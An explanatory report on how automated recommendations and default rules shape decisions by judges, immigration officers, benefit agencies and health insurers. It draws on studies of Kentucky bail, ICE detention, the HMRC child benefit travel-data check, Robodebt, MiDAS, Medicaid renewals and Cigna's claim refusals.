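*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, though with online workers instead of officials. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand so they could plant the kinds of errors language models had made on the same task. Some participants, chosen at random, only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong,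 while the others also had to enter the right one.

People who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections. They missed more of the planted errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent, though the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The paper's abstract emphasizes the missed errors, but having to enter the figure did not lower overall accuracy on this task.

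That balance counts both kinds of mistake equally, which is reasonable for emissions figures but not for immigration enforcement. Suppose a box for reasons deters caseworkers from rejecting ten sound recommendations and ten unsound ones. Accuracy stays the same, but ten people face unwarranted enforcement action that a caseworker would otherwise have stopped.

Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but this didn't make them meaningfully more careful. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Participants who viewed AI and automation more favourably missed more errors, but the type of error mattered even more. Participants caught 82 percent of slips such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. A benefits or immigration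 officer who has to apply complicated rules probably faces more errors of the second kind.

Some evidence suggests that small amounts of paperwork also affect officials with real power over people. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) cites work by Mummolo showing that when the New York City police department required more documentation for street stops, officers made fewer of them and their searches turned up contraband more often. Officers seem to have dropped the stops they had least reason to make. New York required the paperwork for taking an intrusive action, whereas IPIC requires it for rejecting one.

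Newer systems could widen the difference in effort between accepting a recommendation and rejecting it. If a language model drafts the whole decision letter, a reviewer who agrees can sign it, but one who disagrees has to write another. Approval prompts in AI agents raise a similar problem because accepting often takes one click.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation to an existing prediction

Institutions tend to introduce a recommendation and the prediction behind it together, so it is usually hard to tell which one officials respond to. Kentucky's courts, however, already had the prediction when the 2011 bail law added a recommendation.

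A judge's bail decision can keep a defendant in jail before trial. McKay describes the case of Keith White, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. A judge set bail at $7,500. White couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

In the period Albright studied, a court officer interviewed each arrested person, filled in a sheet of twelve questions and phoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the number of points. A person arrested with another case pending got 7 points. An earlier misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a verified local address added 2 points each. Someone with all four would score 13, the top of the moderate range. If they also couldn't show a means of support, they would score 14 and count as high risk.

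From 8 June 2011, the law recommended no money bail for defendants who scored 13 or lower, and made no recommendation for those who scored higher. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough.

Albright compares two theories of how the law should have affected bail decisions. If recommendations matter only because they convey a prediction, the law should not have changed those decisions, since judges could already hear the risk level. If recommendations reduce the consequences judges face for some mistakes, decisions without money bail should have become more common, but only for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

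#### Comparing groups before and after the law

Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The first design, differences-in-differences, compares the change among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants. Both groups faced the same courts in the same months, so the high-risk group gives an idea of what would have happened to the other group without the recommendation.

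Before the law, 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants got no money bail. That share then rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

One weakness is that the study has less than three months of comparable cases from before the law, because Kentucky had changed its scoring in March 2011. The law also directed officers to issue citations for many minor offences instead of making arrests. Albright removed those offences from the data, because otherwise the mix of defendants reaching the judges would have changed at the same time as the recommendation.

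#### Comparing defendants on either side of the line

The second design compares defendants just below and just above the cutoff between 13 and 14 points. They are nearly alike, but only those with 13 or fewer points got the recommendation. After the law, those just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get no money bail than those just above it.

The recommendation accounts for only part of that gap. The people just below the line were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had felony convictions. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, a method economists call differences-in-discontinuities, leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 got no money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of nearly 40 percent.

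The law also required court officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which they could previously leave out of the conversation. If some judges were hearing the level for the first time, part of the 6.2 points came from the prediction.

Albright estimated how often judges had used the level by looking at the border between low and moderate risk. The recommendation was the same on both sides of that border, so any gap there should come from the label. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80 percent of cases. At most, then, the 6.2 points include a fifth of the effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high". The earlier data imply that this label effect was no larger than 8.1 points, so the lowest estimate for the recommendation is

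6.2 − (0.20 × 8.1) = 4.6 percentage points.

The recommendation therefore led judges to drop money bail for roughly five or six more defendants in every hundred near the line, an increase of 30 to 40 percent. The true uncertainty is wider than this range, which accounts for the change in how judges used risk levels but not for chance variation in the data. The estimates from the short period before the law are especially noisy.

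A simpler check supports the result. The label gave judges almost no new information about defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and scored zero, because their low risk would have been obvious anyway. Yet the share of these defendants who got no money bail rose by about 15 percentage points after the law, from 66 percent.

In a March 2024 draft, Albright put the increase for defendants near the line at 50 percent, and McKay's article also uses that figure. The 2025 version gives 30 to 40 percent for those defendants, and about 50 percent before adjustment for the whole low- and moderate-risk group.

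### Who gets the blame

Albright attributes the change to judges expecting less blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended the release.

Under the earlier formula for the cautious choice, a judge who minds a bad release four times as much as an unnecessary jailing has a cut-off of 20 percent. If a recommendation to release halves how much the judge minds a bad release, the cut-off rises to 33 percent, and a defendant with a 30 percent risk goes home. If going against a recommendation to detain instead doubles how much the judge minds a bad release, the cut-off falls to 11 percent, and a defendant with a 15 percent risk goes to jail.

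The Kentucky data fit this account but don't prove it. The law also required judges to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, but that took only a couple of words on the phone, so effort is probably not the main explanation. Some judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, and that motive is harder to distinguish from a wish to avoid blame.

Judicial elections are a better test of whether officials follow recommendations to avoid blame, because an election changes how closely the public watches a judge without changing the tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* examines bail decisions by judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The number of defendants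 who missed court or were arrested again changed little, so the extra detentions don't seem to have made the public much safer.

Albright also mentions a school therapist who said how hard it would be to let a student go after a system had labelled the student high risk. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's argument that a score alone can work like a recommendation, though an anecdote can't show how common this is.

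Following a recommendation protects the official even when the recommendation is wrong. Albright recounts a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of errors in calculating the sentences recommended under sentencing guidelines. When an arithmetic error made the recommendation too high or too low, it affected the sentence the judge imposed. The judges had the rest of the case in front of them but did not fully correct for the error.

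This also weakens the common defence that an automated recommendation is only one of many things an official considers. A company gave this answer when researchers found racial bias in its health care algorithm, and the Home Office's position on IPIC is similar. Kentucky's judges also heard plenty of other information and could easily depart from the recommendation, but it still changed many of their decisions.

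Kentucky's tool was a points sheet, far simpler than a current AI model. But a judge's fear of blame depends more on who would look responsible afterwards than on how the tool calculated the risk, so there is little reason to expect the effect to disappear with a better model. If officials and the public believe that the model is usually right, overriding it may become even harder to defend.

### What superiors expect

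Judges have more freedom to disagree with a recommendation than immigration officers, who answer to a supervisor. Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used an automated risk assessment to recommend whom to detain while their immigration cases continue. Evans and Koulish were the first researchers to obtain the tool's algorithm. In *Manipulating Risk* (2020), they concluded that enforcement policy determined its recommendations more than evidence of danger or flight risk did.

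The tool could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when ICE removed the release option. Hausman compared decisions just before and after the change. Assuming the people ICE arrested did not change overnight, an abrupt change in the results should come from the new software. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent.

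On the same day, ICE also changed the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds, so supervisors reviewed fewer cases before detention. After the update, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Because the changes took effect together, Hausman can't say how much the missing release option, the new scores and the lost referrals each reduced releases. The study provides good evidence that the update as a whole roughly halved releases, but weaker evidence than Kentucky's about the effect of recommendations alone.

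Officers could have made up for the missing option by overriding more of the tool's recommendations to detain, but they did so only slightly more often. When they did order a release against a recommendation, supervisors became more likely to overrule them, so an officer who noticed this would have had good reason to stop trying.

Officers had not liked the earlier release recommendations either, and overrode well over half of them. But an option that officers usually reject can still affect who is released. Suppose the tool recommends release for 100 people, and officers agree in 40 of those cases. If officers almost never release anyone the tool says to detain, removing the release option means that most of those 40 people stay locked up.

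A British tool for reviewing GPS tags on migrants also lacked the most lenient option. It could recommend that a person keep an ankle tag or move to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint reader. According to Privacy International, it could not recommend an end to tracking, and the forms it generated had no standard text for that outcome. Over about three months in 2023, when the Home Office used the tool for every quarterly review, officials ended tracking in only 0.9 percent of cases. Without the rate from before the tool, we can't tell whether the missing option caused this or officials would rarely have ended tracking anyway.

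The tool's training materials also show how managers can make one answer safer for officials than another. If an official kept the ankle tag on, a quality check produced a report with feedback. If the official decided to move someone to the handheld device, the check could find the case unsuitable and send it back for amendment. Keeping the tag on therefore avoided the risk of having to redo the case. The Home Office says it stopped using this tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it improved efficiency.

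Managers can get this result without setting targets or announcing a new policy, by changing which recommendations the software offers and which decisions come back for more work. Hausman suggests that agencies should be as open about these changes as about any other change of policy.

### When officials ignore the recommendation

Officials still reject many recommendations. In Kentucky, adding the law's 15-point effect to the earlier 31 percent suggests that about 46 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants got no money bail after the law, so judges still departed from the recommendation in roughly half of these cases. In work by Stevenson and Doleac that Hausman cites, judges overrode 57 percent of recommendations for diversion, which keeps an offender out of the usual punishment, and 27 percent of recommendations against it.

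The American Constitution Society (2018), a legal policy group, published a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia that used risk tools to keep low-risk people out of jail and prison. The brief concludes that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates, even though the tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. Some judges followed the recommendations closely and others hardly at all.

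This result and Albright's can both be true because they concern different outcomes. Albright measured whether judges set money bail at the first decision, while the brief measured incarceration. A defendant who can afford bail goes home either way, so if judges drop money bail mostly for people who would have paid it, lenient decisions rise but the jail population does not fall. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail payments rose 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory, which is close to Albright's 15. Together, the findings should lower expectations of what a recommendation can achieve, and a state that wants fewer people in jail has to measure its jail population directly.

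Officials seem more likely to accept a recommendation when it matches what they already tend to do. The immigration officers rejected most recommendations to release and almost none to detain. But in another group of criminal courts that Hausman cites, judges overrode only 12 percent of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain. This contrast makes it less likely that reviewers generally resist leniency and welcome severity.

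If so, the override rate is a poor measure of a recommendation's influence. Officers who never override a recommendation to detain might have detained the same people without it, just as employees who stay in a pension that enrolled them automatically might have joined anyway. Kentucky's judges overrode about half of the recommendations, but the recommendation still changed what happened to about 15 in 100 defendants in the group. To measure influence, an institution has to compare decisions made with and without the recommendation, as Albright did.

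#### Whether overrides improve decisions

An override may not mean that human review is working. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) tested whether it does for bail judges in one city, whose legal task was to release most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. They developed statistical methods to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

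They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For most judges, the overrides were no better than random choices. If the same is true elsewhere, making overrides easier could leave affected people worse off on average, since some would go to jail because of a judge's mistaken hunch. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that courts could cut jail populations by 42 percent without increasing crime if an algorithm made the bail decisions.

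These comparisons measure a decision by whether it correctly predicts misconduct. That is a fair standard for bail, where the law gives judges that task, but it fits other decisions less well. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation because the person is seriously ill may be right even if the software correctly estimated the chance of removal. One judge in ten did at least as well as the algorithm, so the findings do not show that overrides are useless. An institution could try to learn what those judges notice that the others miss.

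Overrides can also be unfair, because people with the same score and the same recommendation can get different results if judges override it more often for some groups. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that judges follow recommendations inconsistently for different types of defendants, and that Kentucky's risk tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. Hausman describes a similar pattern in earlier bail research, in which judges often set high bonds for defendants with low predicted risk, particularly if they were Black.

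To judge its reviewers, an institution needs to know which of the system's recommendations they overrode and whether each override was right, not just how often they disagreed. In bail cases, the ordinary records can show whether an override was right only if the judge released the defendant.

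## What happens to people who do not reply

A reviewer can only consider what is in the file, and if the affected person has not answered a letter, the file may contain little beyond the reason the system flagged them. The institution then needs a rule for whether to keep paying until somebody finds evidence against the person, or stop paying until the person sends evidence in their own favour. This rule determines who bears the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is missing.

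In the British child benefit system, the effect of not replying changes when the child turns 16. After HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, approves a claim for a newborn, it may have no further contact with the parents until that birthday, and the payments continue without any action from them. From then on, parents have to confirm that the child is staying in education, or the payments stop.

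### How much silence proves

Silence is evidence against someone only if people who aren't entitled are more likely to stay silent than people who are. Bayes' rule shows how much it should count:

odds that a silent person is not entitled = odds before the letter × (share of non-entitled people who stay silent / share of entitled people who stay silent)

In a hypothetical example, an agency flags 1,000 people, of whom 400 have moved abroad and 600 have not. If 90 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second fail to reply, 480 people do not reply in total. Of these, 120, or one in four, have not moved abroad and are entitled to their money.

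Now suppose the agency sends a longer and more confusing letter, and 40 percent of the entitled people fail to reply. The number of people who do not reply is then 600, and two in five of them are entitled. If the agency treats silence as proof of ineligibility, it will record 120 more ineligible claimants than before, and the check will look more successful because the letter was worse, although nobody else has moved abroad.

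How much an agency can infer from silence also depends on what it is trying to establish. Someone who has emigrated may never see a letter sent to their old address, so silence is fairly good evidence of emigration. It is much weaker evidence of lying, because honest people miss letters too, as Teddy Broe did in Michigan. Many eligible people may also stay silent even when a reply is worth a lot to them, like the American patients who kept bad drug plans.

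### Britain's travel-data check

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. In 2024 HMRC began a pilot that used Home Office travel data to find claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, investigated the pilot and what followed.

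The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries. Airlines send passengers' details before departure, so the records include people who cancelled or missed their flight. The pilot scheme also used only flight records, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.

The Home Office flagged claimants who seemed to have been out of the UK for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then looked at payroll records, which employers file for income tax, and removed from the check anyone who clearly still had a job in the UK. For the rest, HMRC suspended payment at once and wrote to ask for proof of residence. People who didn't respond lost their entitlement. HMRC had first tried telephone interviews but stopped because few claimants attended.

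This was data matching, without machine learning, and HMRC says that staff made each decision to suspend or end a payment.

#### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025, after making three changes to the process. The most damaging change was moving the payroll check to the end. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and it thought the check was too complicated for their temporary replacements. A claimant with an ordinary job in Britain could now lose the payment first and have to prove residence afterwards, even though HMRC already held the evidence.

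HMRC also lengthened the form for people who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area, from 5 pages and 14 questions in the pilot to 14 pages and 73 questions. HMRC never tested the longer version. It can't say how many claimants received it, but believes that most did.

The third change was an accident. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the check more likely to flag parents for an absence before their child was born.

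Claimants had to send return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. Some could not prove when they had returned because they had never made the trip. *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, an article by the Northern Irish news site The Detail, describes a mother who did not board her flight because her child had a seizure at the departure gate, and another who was in intensive care with sepsis when she should have been flying to Portugal.

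The check worked worst in Northern Ireland, where many people fly home through Dublin and cross the land border by road. HMRC's chief executive reported to Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there (90 percent) were eligible (Marks, 2026). An HMRC official had earlier told the committee that the pilot probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, which may have been too few for anyone to spot the pattern.

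HMRC had foreseen that it would suspend payments to some eligible people, and expected them to face a "small additional administrational burden". It preferred this to asking every family to reconfirm its claim periodically. That preference had some justification, since the enquiries reached fewer than 1 percent of families. But for those families, answering 73 questions after payments have stopped is a much greater burden than filling in a form every few years while payments continue.

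#### The outcomes

The National Audit Office compared the two stages using every match HMRC investigated, including those it cleared through payroll records. The figures are from April 2026.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
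| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet resolved | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Together, the two eligible groups made up 46 percent of people in the pilot and 59 percent in the rollout. The difference in harm was larger, because the 527 people with payroll records in the pilot never lost a payment. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 people in the pilot, 39 percent of whom turned out to be eligible. In the rollout, it suspended payments to all 23,794 people.

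The National Audit Office put the number of eligible claimants suspended without warning at "over 8000" in its press release. That figure leaves out another 5,327 who also lost their payments and whom HMRC later cleared through payroll records. Including them, the total is about 14,000.

Restoring the payroll check to its old place would have improved the selection of cases, but it would have spared at most those 5,327 families, fewer than four in ten of those whose payments were wrongly suspended. The other 8,829 would still have lost their money while HMRC investigated, because the default was to suspend first.

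HMRC backdated the payments it reinstated. It could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. According to monthly figures from Marks, about 1,600 of the roughly 14,400 people HMRC eventually found eligible were still waiting for that decision at the end of December, at least two months after losing the payment. By April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

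### Why HMRC first reported more than 70 percent

In January 2026 Marks told MPs that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 of the claimants as eligible by the end of December, according to the transcript in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). That was 71 percent, a much worse figure than 59 percent. He put confirmed ineligible claims at only 5 percent. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), the web page for a later parliamentary inquiry, repeats that HMRC had reinstated payments in over 70 percent of cases.

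The eligible share appeared to fall because the January figure Marks gave was wrong, not because HMRC was working through harder cases. His corrected table shows 12,800 eligible claimants at the end of December, or 54 percent of the total. The number has risen every month since, reaching about 14,400, or roughly 60 percent, in July.

*Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of HMRC's correction letter, attributes the error to faulty recording. HMRC had included cases that it assessed for risk but never opened as enquiries, so some of the 17,048 had never lost a payment.

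The 5 percent was also misleading because HMRC had not yet ruled on most of the people who hadn't replied. Marks told the MPs that about 5,600 enquiries were still open because the customer had not responded to calls or letters, "so is deemed to have left the country". In the corrected table, open enquiries fell from 10,000 to 500 between the end of December and the end of February, while the eligible total rose by 900 and the ineligible total by 8,600.

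Many of the findings against claimants therefore probably rest on a failure to reply, though neither HMRC's table nor the auditors' breakdown separates people who sent inadequate proof from people who sent none. Most of those who didn't reply may well have emigrated, but their silence isn't independent evidence that the travel data were right, because HMRC's procedure counted silence as confirmation.

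Appeals give a rough check on how many findings of ineligibility were wrong. In the pilot, claimants overturned around 14 percent of them, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. In the rollout, the ineligible total had fallen by only about 3 percent between February and July, with some appeals still to come. HMRC may have made fewer mistakes the second time. But people who missed the first letter may also have missed the decision, and an appeal rate doesn't count errors that nobody contests.

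### Why the rollout is not a clean experiment

The fall from 54 to 38 percent ineligible does not measure the effect of dropping the payroll check. The comparison already includes the people the check cleared in both stages, and the longer search period and the longer form changed at the same time.

HMRC then changed the process again while the cases were open. From late October it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, gave them four more weeks to respond, and brought back a simpler payroll check that tended to favour the claimant. HMRC thinks the telephone confirmations explain the lower share of ineligible claims. The National Audit Office agrees that they probably made eligibility easier to establish.

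If HMRC is right, some of the 59 percent may not have been entitled. Some of the 38 percent may have been entitled but never saw the letter. Neither share measures exactly how many families had left Britain, because both depend on what HMRC accepted as proof and what it assumed when it received none.

The comparison also can't show the effect of immediate suspension, because HMRC suspended people immediately in both stages. To measure that effect, HMRC would have to flag claimants in the same way, randomly choose which to suspend at once and which to give a month's notice, and then trace a sample of those who never replied. Without tracing them, HMRC would not know whether a higher number of terminations came from people who had emigrated or people who had not opened their letters.

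### A month's notice

HMRC had a reason besides saving money for suspending payments first. In an internal report obtained by The Detail, it wrote that suspension had the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". Suspension could plausibly make eligible parents more likely to respond, because they are more likely to notice missing money than an official letter. But by then their payments have already stopped, which responding to the letter was supposed to prevent.

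In the second rollout, which began in March 2026, HMRC writes to claimants first and continues to pay them for at least a month. If a claimant doesn't reply, it suspends the payment and allows another month before deciding. People who read their post can now clear up a mistake without losing anything, and those who don't still get the warning of a missing payment before they lose the entitlement.

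At the same time, HMRC also put the payroll check back at the start, added ferry and rail data, stopped checking Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland, shortened the form and cut the required proof from four items to two. A month may still be too little time to reply. One adviser told HMRC that its letters can take weeks to arrive, The Detail reports. HMRC can't use payroll records to clear people who are self-employed or living on benefits.

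A family with the average number of children receives about £170 a month, so paying 9,300 ineligible families for one more month would cost HMRC about £1.6 million. That is less than 3 percent of the £60 million HMRC estimates it saved from the first rollout. HMRC could try to recover the money, though this may be difficult once people live abroad.

The £60 million works out at roughly £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or about three years of benefit for an average family, so it must cover much more than the payments HMRC stopped in the first few months. If HMRC wrongly ended an eligible person's claim because they didn't reply, the money they lost would count as a saving too. HMRC originally projected £366 million over five years and a return of £14 for every £1 spent. Marks now expects less than the government's published estimate of roughly £350 million.

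Early results from the second rollout look better than they probably are. By late July HMRC had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new enquiries and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. Marks compares this with 39 percent in the first rollout, but the new figure excludes people whom the payroll check cleared at the start. Excluding such people from the first rollout too raises its rate to about 50 percent. On that basis there is no sign yet that HMRC is choosing cases more accurately, though the 650 may be unrepresentative because claimants who do not reply take longer to process. The clearer gain is that eligible people who reply in time keep their money.

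### Robodebt and MiDAS

When people did not reply, two older systems filled the gaps in their data with assumptions and then sent those people a bill. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared what people on benefits had reported earning with their annual tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person sent no payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

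Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so averaging could create a debt that the person did not owe. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives them an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including the ones when they earned nothing. The person could correct this only by finding payslips that were sometimes years old.

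In 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated this way. In 2021 a Federal Court judge approved a class action settlement and found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million under the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

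Michigan's MiDAS also averaged earnings, but it recorded a finding of fraud, not just a debt, against people who did not reply. The state reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and reversed 20,965 of them, an error rate of 93 percent. That rate may not apply to the larger totals sometimes quoted, which include cases that staff had handled. In 2022 Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement with claimants.

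Both systems made it easy to accuse people and hard for them to answer. HMRC's check did too, but HMRC corrected most of the mistakes within months, partly because claimants rang in large numbers and journalists and MPs took up their cases. HMRC's accusation was also easier to disprove, because a parent can show that they live in Belfast more easily than a former waiter can reconstruct a year of shifts.

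### Renewing Medicaid without a reply

American states must regularly check whether people on Medicaid still qualify. Federal rules require a state to first use information it already has, such as wage records and data from other benefit programmes. If this confirms that a person qualifies, the state renews their cover without them having to do anything, which officials call *ex parte* renewal.

If the data don't show whether a person is still eligible, the default reverses. The state sends a form, and a person who fails to return it loses cover even if they are still eligible. Two people with the same income can therefore face opposite defaults because one has a regular employer and the other is paid in cash.

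The largest test began in spring 2023, when states resumed disenrolment after suspending most of it for three years because of the pandemic. By September 2024, they had renewed more than 56 million people and disenrolled more than 25 million, according to a tracker kept by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Sixty-one percent of those renewed had not needed to fill in a form, while 69 percent of those disenrolled lost cover for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form.

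Out of every 100 people whose cases the states completed, about 42 kept their coverage without doing anything and 27 kept it by returning a form. About 21 lost it over paperwork, and 10 because the state found them ineligible.

Some of the 21 had probably found other insurance and saw no reason to reply. Others still needed Medicaid. In a 2024 KFF survey, nearly half of the adults who had lost coverage said they had since re-enrolled, so the state had removed many people and then had to process them again weeks or months later.

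Renewal from existing data can also go wrong. In 2023 federal officials found that many states were checking the eligibility of whole households instead of individuals. Children often qualify at higher incomes than their parents, but if the data couldn't confirm the parents' eligibility, these states sent the whole family a form and cut off the children when nobody returned it. States had to restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people.

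#### Checking whether people work

Many adults on Medicaid will soon have to provide more information. A federal law passed in July 2025 requires them to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, or an equivalent income, unless they qualify for an exemption. The requirement applies mainly to people covered by the expansion of Medicaid to low-income adults. States must start checking by 1 January 2027 and repeat the check at least every six months, though the health secretary can give a state more time to start if it is making a good-faith effort to comply.

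The law follows the same order of steps as ordinary renewal. Where possible, a state must use reliable data it can already get before asking the person for anything. If it can't confirm that someone meets the requirement or is exempt, it must send a notice, allow 30 days for a reply and continue the cover during that time. If the person doesn't reply within the 30 days, the cover ends.

The number of people who lose insurance will therefore depend heavily on how much the states can find out for themselves. Payroll records can confirm a steady job, but they are less useful for a cleaner with several private clients, a volunteer, or someone looking after a disabled relative. A medical exemption may depend on records in a different system. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that the requirement would leave about 5 million more people uninsured by 2034.

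Arkansas tried a similar requirement in 2018. It used existing data to excuse many people from reporting, but the rest had to report their hours or their exemption every month, at first only through a website. About 18,000 people lost cover before a court stopped the scheme. In a survey published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. A third of those subject to it had heard nothing about it. The researchers found no increase in employment.

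## Automatic approval and automatic refusal

Automatic approval and automatic refusal are decisions that take effect without human review. A health insurer's software, for example, compares a patient's request with a set of rules and approves or refuses it, often within seconds. It can refuse a request even when the patient has completed all the paperwork. The same code may make both kinds of decision, but their mistakes affect different people. Whoever pays the bills loses money on a wrong approval and has the records to look for it, while a patient who is wrongly refused has to notice the mistake and appeal.

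### Who finds the mistakes

Many large American employers pay their employees' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Six are suing UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, alleging that it improperly approved claims and charged undisclosed fees, according to Emerson (2026), in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*. No court has tested the accusations. An employer that large can have auditors compare thousands of payments with the plan's rules and can afford lawyers if they find a pattern, whereas a patient sees a single refusal and can't tell whether it was a mistake or happens to everyone.

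This difference can make an insurer's rules too strict even if nobody there wants to harm patients. The bail formula, c₁ / (c₁ + c₂), also applies here, where c₁ is how bad a wrong refusal is and c₂ is how bad a wrong approval is. If both are equally bad, the insurer should refuse a request when it is more than 50 percent likely to be unjustified.

Now suppose the insurer hears about only 12 percent of its wrong refusals and counts only those. Its cut-off becomes

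0.12 / (0.12 + 1) = 11 percent,

and it will refuse a request that has an 85 percent chance of being justified. The 12 percent is close to the share of refusals that people in private Medicare plans appeal. The calculation leaves out regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity, which all make wrong refusals more expensive. On the other hand, an insurer that loses an appeal usually pays only what it owed in the first place, so even the refusals it hears about may cost it little.

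Wrong approvals can also hurt patients, since someone who has unnecessary back surgery still bears the pain and the risk. Approving everything is therefore less obviously kind in medicine than in a benefit system, where the worst result for an overpaid family is usually a demand for repayment.

### How a request passes through the system

After treating a patient, a doctor's office sends the insurer a claim with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks that the patient is insured, that the office hasn't already billed for the same visit, and that the codes fit the insurer's policy. If the claim passes, the insurer usually pays without anyone looking at it. If a code is missing, the software may send the claim back. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary.

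Some treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, called prior authorization. The doctor's office sends the codes and usually some medical notes, and software or a nurse compares them with written criteria. If the request meets the criteria, approval can be immediate. Otherwise it goes to a more senior reviewer or back to the doctor's office for more documents. The patient normally goes untreated in the meantime, so a slow answer has much the same effect as a refusal.

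According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026), a trade press article, insurers that long used AI to process claims are now moving it into decisions on requests made before treatment. A refusal at that stage can leave a patient without the treatment, whereas refusing a claim afterward leaves them with a bill.

### Cigna's code check

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain that led his own doctor to suspect a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test in 2021 confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 for the test, telling him it was not medically necessary.

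The refusal came through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which checks whether a claim has a diagnosis code for which Cigna's policy covers the procedure. This code matching is far simpler than a current AI model. Cigna describes the process in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a Californian class action, and says it designed PxDx to speed up approvals. Claims without a suitable code go to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign off the refusal.

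Accounts differ on what the medical directors do at that point. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors did not see any patient records. Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors review the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

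According to the same records, one medical director refused about 60,000 claims in a single month. Even if she had done nothing else for 160 working hours, she would have had less than ten seconds for each, so the argument holds without the 1.2-second figure.

A quick refusal can still be correct. If a policy doesn't cover a test for a certain diagnosis, reading the patient's whole file won't change the policy. But reading the file could help a patient whose doctor entered an incomplete code, or who has a second condition that justifies the test. Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 were in that position.

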